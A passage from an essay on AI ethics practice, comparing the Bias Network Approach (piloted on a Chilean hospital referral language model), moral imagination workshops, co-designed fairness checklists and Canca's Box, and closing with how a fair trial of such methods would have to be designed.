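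But the objection applies more to careless measurement than to measurement itself. Researchers found the racial gap in the health-care algorithm, which used cost as a proxy for medical need, by measuring patients' health. Critics can also use measurement theory to challenge a number, for example by arguing that it leaves out part of the concept. They can even reject an accurate measure because of how people use it, on the grounds of consequential validity. Wallach and colleagues add that measurement can include interviews and other qualitative methods, and that better measurements do not automatically lead to better policies.

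The objection is stronger as a prediction about organisations. A manager with a target for false positive rates and no target for respectful treatment will probably focus on false positives. Adding metrics may not help. If the welfare department tried to measure respect by counting complaints, a low count could mean either that investigators were polite or that applicants were afraid to complain.

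The department can at least keep the uncounted parts in its definition. Its systematised concept of fairness might have three parts: few needless investigations, letters that applicants can understand, and respectful treatment by investigators. The developers would report a rate for the first. For the other two, a caseworker could interview twenty people who had been investigated and write a report of what they said. The official who approves the launch would have to read and sign both reports, and could refuse approval because of the second even if every number in the first was good.

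## Bias maps, checklists and guided discussion

A caseworker might learn from interviews that many applicants misunderstand the welfare department's letters, but the developers would still have to work out which of their own decisions made this misunderstanding matter. They could do this in a guided discussion, with someone from outside the team asking about each decision and its consequences. Arriagada-Bruneau, who objected that Zajko asked too much of developers, proposed this kind of discussion and called it the Bias Network Approach.

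### How the Bias Network Approach works

In *A Bias Network Approach (BNA) to Encourage Ethical Reflection Among AI Developers*, Arriagada-Bruneau, López and Davidoff (2024) tried the approach on a medical AI project. They complain that researchers usually assign each bias to one stage of development and propose a separate remedy for it. The resulting list can overwhelm a small team, and a bias that developers remove at one stage can return later if its cause remains.

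The method needs two teams. One consists of the developers. The other consists of "prompters", who ask questions and avoid telling the developers what to do. At least one prompter should have technical training in AI, and the others should come from philosophy, ethics or the social sciences. In outline, the two teams proceed as follows:

1. The prompters show the developers a diagram of the usual stages of an AI project, with biases from the research literature placed along it. Societal biases appear mostly near the start, technical ones in the middle and cognitive ones at both ends. Real projects are less orderly, but developers already know this diagram, so it gives them somewhere to begin.
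2. The prompters ask how the team formulated the problem, how that affected the data it collected, which of the biases on the diagram it considered, and whether its thinking changed once the data arrived.
3. The teams look for the sources of each bias. Some are decisions, made by the developers or by outsiders such as a government or a data provider. Others are material limits, such as a shortage of data or staff.
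4. They link these sources to biases and to outcomes. The map separates outcomes in the model before launch from outcomes in the wider system afterwards, and direct causes from indirect influences.
5. The developers discuss the finished map and consider what to change or disclose.

### The waiting-list pilot

The project in the pilot concerned Chile's public hospitals, where the average wait for a specialist exceeded 400 days in 2017. A small team had built a language model that picks out seven kinds of information, such as diseases, body parts and medications, from doctors' and dentists' referrals. The Ministry of Health could use the results to see which conditions had the most people waiting, but it was not yet using the model.

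An ethicist, an informatics engineer and a sociologist, who also wrote the paper, acted as prompters in a two-hour session with three of the developers: a mathematician, a computer engineer and a dentist with expertise in medical informatics. The prompters then transcribed the recording, labelled the transcript with 46 codes for biases and related factors, and grouped the codes into seven themes. Two of the developers came back for a 90-minute session about the results.

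One chain of links began with a lack of data. The developers had no agreement with the ministry and the pandemic had closed off other ways to get data, so they used Chile's transparency law to ask 29 health services for referrals. The services could decline if the request would take too much time, and one developer recalled having to beg. Twenty-three services sent about 5.2 million referrals, in whatever form they kept them. The team decided to annotate only diagnostic texts longer than 100 characters, which made up about 11 percent of the distinct texts.

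The developers also had to choose how many dental referrals to annotate. Dental referrals made up 12 percent of the data, but the team wanted to use its dentist's expertise, so it aimed for roughly equal numbers of dental and medical referrals. The annotated set contained 2,067 dental referrals (41 percent) and 2,933 medical ones.

These two decisions interact, which is a good reason to map biases together. Dental notes tend to be shorter than others. The annotated set had more dental referrals than a proportional sample would, but none of the short ones. A developer who noticed only the 41 percent dental share might cut it to 12 percent, and the model would then learn from fewer dental texts, still with no short ones among them.

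Whether 41 percent is a bias depends on the norm. It is badly wrong for estimating how common dental referrals are, but it may be right for a model that should read dental and medical texts equally well. The ministry can't tell from the map which of these it needs or how much damage the 100-character rule did. To measure the damage, the team could annotate 200 short dental referrals and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on long ones. The pilot didn't include this test.

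The prompts also led the developers to question their goal. One said that the team had cared only about getting the best F1 score and had never asked how that metric would help anyone. Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues call this professional bias, a narrowness that comes from engineers' training, and want researchers to treat it as a separate type of bias. It could equally be described as adopting a field's usual norm without asking whether it suits the case, as the health-care industry did when it judged its algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Talking with outsiders seems a sensible remedy, because a team can't tell from its score on a metric whether it chose the right one.

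The developers liked the method. One found thinking about biases "pretty overwhelming" because each one led to others, but said that mapping them helped the team "not get lost". The same developer then added another bias, which is that richer municipalities have better systems for managing data because municipalities fund primary care. But the method doesn't specify when to stop adding biases, and a map with 60 of them might be no easier to use than a list.

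The pilot is weak evidence. It covered one team, which was already concerned about ethics, and an existing model, so the discussion came too late to affect the original choice of data. The method's inventors asked the questions, coded the answers and then asked the developers for their opinion, which may have encouraged politeness. They report no change in the model. They also had no comparison group, and a thoughtful colleague might have raised the 100-character rule in the same two hours without a diagram.

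### What the map keeps of social theory

The map keeps the idea that institutions produce data. Developers can use it to trace missing entries to a clinic's paper records and then to the poverty of its municipality, whereas a technical review might only record that the entries are missing. The map also keeps part of Harding's demand for strong objectivity, because the developers examine their own training as a source of bias.

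It drops the explanations that particular theories offer. The developers could put municipal inequality on the map without asking why poor municipalities stay poor or who benefits. The published prompts cover the team's decisions but, unlike Draude and colleagues' questions, don't directly address power. Patients were also absent. Someone who had waited 400 days for a dentist might have asked why the ministry wanted a better description of the queue before it paid for more dentists. The diagram starts with formulating a problem for AI, so the prompters themselves would have to add the option of not building a model.

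The largest loss is that the map includes no judgement that a bias is wrong. Two teams could draw identical maps, and one could correct its data while the other only published the map. Fidelity therefore depends on the prompters and on what the organisation does after they leave. A team could reduce this problem by adding four entries to each bias it considers important: the norm, the people affected, the next action and the person responsible. For the 100-character rule, the norm might be that the model works equally well on short and long referrals. The people affected would be patients whose dentists write briefly, the next action would be the test on 200 short referrals, and the person responsible would be the computer engineer.

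### Why one map can serve different experts

An engineer and a sociologist can use the same bias map without sharing a theory of bias. Sociologists call such a thing a boundary object. It is adaptable enough to fit each group's needs and stable enough to remain the same object for all of them. Star and Griesemer (1989), in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, studied the early years of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. Its director, patron, university administrators, amateur collectors and trappers had different concerns, but they had to cooperate to build one collection. A dead bird meant one thing to an amateur birdwatcher and another to a professional biologist, but both could recognise and use the specimen.

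The 100-character rule can work like the specimen. The engineer sees a line of code she can change, the dentist sees the notes the rule removes, the sociologist sees the effect of uneven record-keeping, and a ministry official may see a reason to redesign the referral form. Each can add something to the map that the others wouldn't know, without first learning the others' disciplines.

Star and Griesemer distinguish four types of boundary object: repositories, ideal types, coincident boundaries and standardised forms. The blank diagram of a project resembles an ideal type, a simplified picture that fits no single case exactly. A checklist is closer to a standardised form, which makes different people record the same things. Checklists are easier to compare across projects, while diagrams can more easily accommodate something nobody expected.

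Boundary objects have a drawback for ethics because people can cooperate over one without agreeing. Everyone might accept the label "representation bias" for the dental referrals while the engineer means a sampling error and the sociologist means neglect of poor patients. The disagreement might not surface until someone has to decide how many referrals to annotate. The prompters should therefore ask each person what they mean by a label before it goes on the map.

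### Moral imagination workshops

Arriagada-Bruneau and colleagues compare their method to the moral imagination workshops that Google has run for its engineering teams. *Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (2023) defines moral imagination as the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other perspectives that reveal new options or considerations. Lange, Keeling and colleagues, who wrote the paper, want engineers to see ethics as part of their own job rather than the legal department's.

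The 2023 version has four steps. First, the team states the values behind its work. Second, it reads a story about its technology, set five or ten years in the future, that ends on a cliffhanger. Team members play different roles and argue against one another. Third, the facilitators introduce moral theories as tools for thinking about trade-offs, and the team tries to agree on how to resolve one. Finally, the team writes "responsibility objectives", which can go into its ordinary plans and product requirements.

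*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 70 workshops with about 1,000 participants and identifies 24 ways a workshop can fail to win engineers' trust. In early workshops, philosophical terms such as "deontology" alienated the engineers, so the facilitators switched to plain language. In another workshop, a facilitator misdescribed the team's system, and several engineers visibly withdrew until a colleague with more technical knowledge corrected the mistake. When a senior manager dominated a third workshop, the facilitators collected written answers before further discussion, and junior engineers then challenged some of his points.

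The last step seems to matter most. Teams that put their objectives into their plans kept paying attention to them in later project discussions, whereas workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterwards. This fits the earlier finding that developers postpone vague duties. But a team might choose only objectives that suit its existing plans, a risk Lange and colleagues acknowledge.

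The participants are supposed to supply the ethical judgement themselves, but the facilitators influence it by writing the story and deciding which assumptions to challenge. The workshops also invite teams to ask whether they should pursue a project at all, a question the Bias Network Approach leaves to the prompters. However, engineers play the parts of users and affected communities. An engineer playing a benefit claimant may notice something new, but she can't supply what the claimant knows about living without an address.

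A workshop takes one or two days and works best with 8 to 16 people. A day and a half with twelve engineers takes 18 person-days, plus the time the facilitators spend interviewing the team and writing its story. At least one facilitator has to know both ethics and the technology, and few small employers have someone who does.

The failure modes are useful to anyone planning a guided discussion, including one based on a bias map. They are less useful as evidence that the workshops change products, because most of the authors worked for Google, all the teams volunteered, and nobody formally measured the outcomes. Lange and colleagues describe their conclusions as hypotheses.

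### A checklist written with practitioners

A checklist costs less because it needs no facilitator. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) warn that checklists have often failed when their designers didn't consult the people who had to use them. Airline pilots skipped items that seemed redundant, sometimes with disastrous results, and surgeons at first refused to use surgical checklists.

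They therefore developed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They interviewed 14 people, drafted a list, and revised it after each of two rounds of workshops. Participants marked items that would be easy or difficult for them and commented on storyboards of how a team might use the list. Participants wanted the list to fit their existing work, so it follows the stages of a project, from envisioning a system to monitoring it after launch, and the researchers identified moments when teams already pause.

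Most items in the published *AI Fairness Checklist* prompt discussion rather than a yes-or-no answer. Teams "define fairness criteria", for example, but the list doesn't specify which criteria or thresholds to choose. Some participants had feared that fixed thresholds would be easy to game. One recalled people ticking off security checklists in the belief that this made their software safe. The checklist also warns that examining each demographic group separately can hide harm to people who belong to several, such as older black women.

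This design reduces box-ticking by leaving the ethical judgement to the team. The welfare developers would know that they have to define fairness before training a model, but they would have to decide for themselves whether to equalise false positive rates or predictive values. A team could still tick "define fairness criteria" after choosing whichever metric its model already satisfied. The checklist would work better if someone outside the team had to approve the criteria first.

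Many participants thought a formal process would stop fairness problems from being missed, and that a checklist could make it easier for individuals to raise concerns. One described being an "annoying squeaky wheel" because the process had no set point for raising objections. Others feared for their careers. If management supports it, a formal checklist item gives a junior developer a reason to speak that doesn't depend on her courage. Participants also reported strong pressure to deliver quickly, and one said, "I get paid to go fast."

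Adapting the list takes more work than its length suggests. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 13 practitioners from seven organisations to fit it to their own projects. This involved planning, negotiation and persuading colleagues, which employers seldom recognised as part of the job. The work could also help a team to agree on goals and develop a shared language. Without enough of it, a team can repeat the omissions of an earlier project. Madaio and colleagues mention a team that used a template to document one dataset, then modified it for a second dataset it believed to be similar. The earlier version lacked sections that turned out to be highly relevant to the second dataset.

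### The Box

Canca's Box, from the AI Ethics Lab, leaves less of the decision to discussion. It sorts principles into core ones, which matter for their own sake, and instrumental ones, which matter because they protect the core ones. *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, in Communications of the ACM, lists the core principles as respect for autonomy, beneficence (which here includes avoiding harm) and justice. Privacy, consent, transparency, explainability and accountability are instrumental.

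Developers may substitute one instrumental principle for another. A tool that helps a judge set bail needs to be explainable, so that defendants can challenge it and others can detect errors. Software that saves energy in a car doesn't need to be explainable, because drivers mainly need information about results and safety, and rigorous testing can prevent harm. When core principles conflict, developers should call in an ethics expert. For example, asking every patient for consent to use their data in a system for diagnosing a dangerous infectious disease would delay the system and lead to more infections, but using the data without consent would violate patients' autonomy. If several options remain acceptable after the expert's analysis, the organisation chooses according to its own priorities.

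This division of labour means the Box takes little effort to use in simple cases, and it gives developers a rule for when to ask for help, which neither the map nor the checklist does. But the rule covers only conflicts between core principles. The choice between equal false positive rates and equal predictive values is a conflict within justice, so a developer could reasonably conclude that she doesn't need an expert. The question of how many dental referrals to annotate also involves a conflict within one principle. Under a better rule, she would also ask for help when two readings of one core principle favour different options.

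The classification is debatable. Many people would say that secretly reading someone's diary wrongs them even if it never affects their choices, which suggests that privacy isn't merely instrumental. An ethics expert has no special right to set a city's priorities. She can clarify what each option would mean, but Narayanan's argument for a democratic decision still applies in the welfare case.

| | Who supplies the ethical judgement | Time | Expertise |
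|---|---|---|---|
| Bias Network Approach | Developers, in answer to prompters' questions | Three and a half hours of sessions in the pilot, plus transcription and coding | AI, with ethics or social science |
| Moral imagination workshop | The team, with a scenario and challenges from facilitators | One or two days, plus preparation | Facilitators who know both ethics and engineering |
| Fairness checklist | The team, at each stage of the project | Spread over the whole project, plus adaptation | Someone who can adapt the list and has managers' support |
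| The Box | Developers in simple cases, an ethics expert when core principles conflict | Probably short in simple cases | An ethics expert for hard cases |

### What evaluations of ethics tools have found

The lack of evidence about these methods is typical of responsible AI tools. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024) examined 37 publications that discuss evaluations of such tools. Most evaluations focused on whether people found a tool usable, and few on whether it changed how they developed AI.

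*Evaluation of AI Ethics Tools in Language Models* (Silva, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) shows that even studying developers' opinions can take a lot of work. The researchers found 213 tools and selected four that developers could apply to a finished language model. Model Cards, FactSheets and ALTAI (the European expert group's assessment list) are questionnaires or forms for describing a model. Microsoft's Harms Modeling asks developers to rate possible harms by severity, scale, probability and frequency.

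Only three developers tried all four tools. They were from the researchers' own group and had built a model for Portuguese. They gave ALTAI an average of 2 out of 5, partly because they couldn't understand some of its questions even with the glossary. The researchers then tried the two highest-rated tools, Model Cards and Harms Modeling, with 11 developers of four other Portuguese models. The study took 35 interviews of about an hour each, and the researchers spent roughly two more hours documenting each one.

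Ten of the 11 developers completed the final questionnaire. None had assessed the ethics of their model before. Eight thought Harms Modeling had revealed more ethical considerations, but eight also said they would rather use Model Cards again, which they found shorter and more specific. Three said they would definitely reuse their preferred tool, five said "maybe" and two said no. Developers may therefore prefer a tool that is easier to fill in over one that finds more problems, and a study that measured only satisfaction would rate the easier tool higher.

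Team members often disagreed about their model's risks even after discussing the model together. Each team answered the questions as a group, and its members later stated separately whether their model had each of 24 risks. Members disagreed in 38 of the 96 combinations of team and risk. Two people who had built the same model and attended the same interviews disagreed about ten risks, including toxic language. The final form allowed only yes or no, so some of these disagreements may be about how large a risk must be to count.

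Silva and colleagues conclude that the tools helped with general concerns but missed problems specific to Portuguese, such as regional expressions. The questionnaire results are less clear, since seven of the ten developers thought one of the tools had addressed the poor representation of Brazilian culture. These are opinions about the tools, and the researchers didn't check whether the models had the risks or whether any developer reduced them. The first three developers pointed out that changing a finished model is often impractical, which is a good reason to hold such discussions earlier.

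Research on toolkits suggests two more reasons for low uptake. Wong and colleagues analysed 27 toolkits in *Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) and recommended more support for non-technical work, for involving people without technical backgrounds and for collective action. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021) notes that developers may misuse or ignore tools that don't fit their workflow and their employer's incentives. The toolkit in Dong's experiment worked well, but the experiment had two sessions and nobody in it had a product to deliver.

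### What a trial would have to measure

A fair trial of the Bias Network Approach would compare it with other sessions of the same length. An employer could randomly assign some teams to a session with prompters and a map, some to the same prompters without a map, and some to an ordinary meeting about bias. If the first two groups did equally well, the employer could use the prompters without the map.

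The main outcome should be what teams change. Before the sessions, each team would record its target variable, data, threshold and launch plan. Three months later, reviewers who didn't know which session a team had attended would compare these records with the actual system. They would count only changes that reduced a harm, because a team might delete a race column but keep the postcode, which can act as a proxy for race.

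Real projects have unknown faults, so the trial should include a practice project whose faults the researchers know. Sociologists and people affected by similar systems could help choose these faults, which would also test fidelity. Suppose the project has ten faults, including a rule that excludes short records. Teams with a map might find eight and correct two, while teams in an ordinary meeting find five and correct four. A questionnaire about awareness would favour the map, although the ordinary meeting led to twice as many corrections. The researchers should also count the harmless features that teams report as biases, because a method that makes developers suspect everything would waste their time.

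The trial should count the hours spent on the prompters' preparation and on coding recordings, as well as the developers' time in the room. It would also have to be larger than any study so far. If 30 percent of teams normally make a worthwhile change and the map raises this to 60 percent, a trial with 20 teams in each group has about an even chance of detecting the difference. With about 40 teams in each group, the chance rises to roughly 80 percent.
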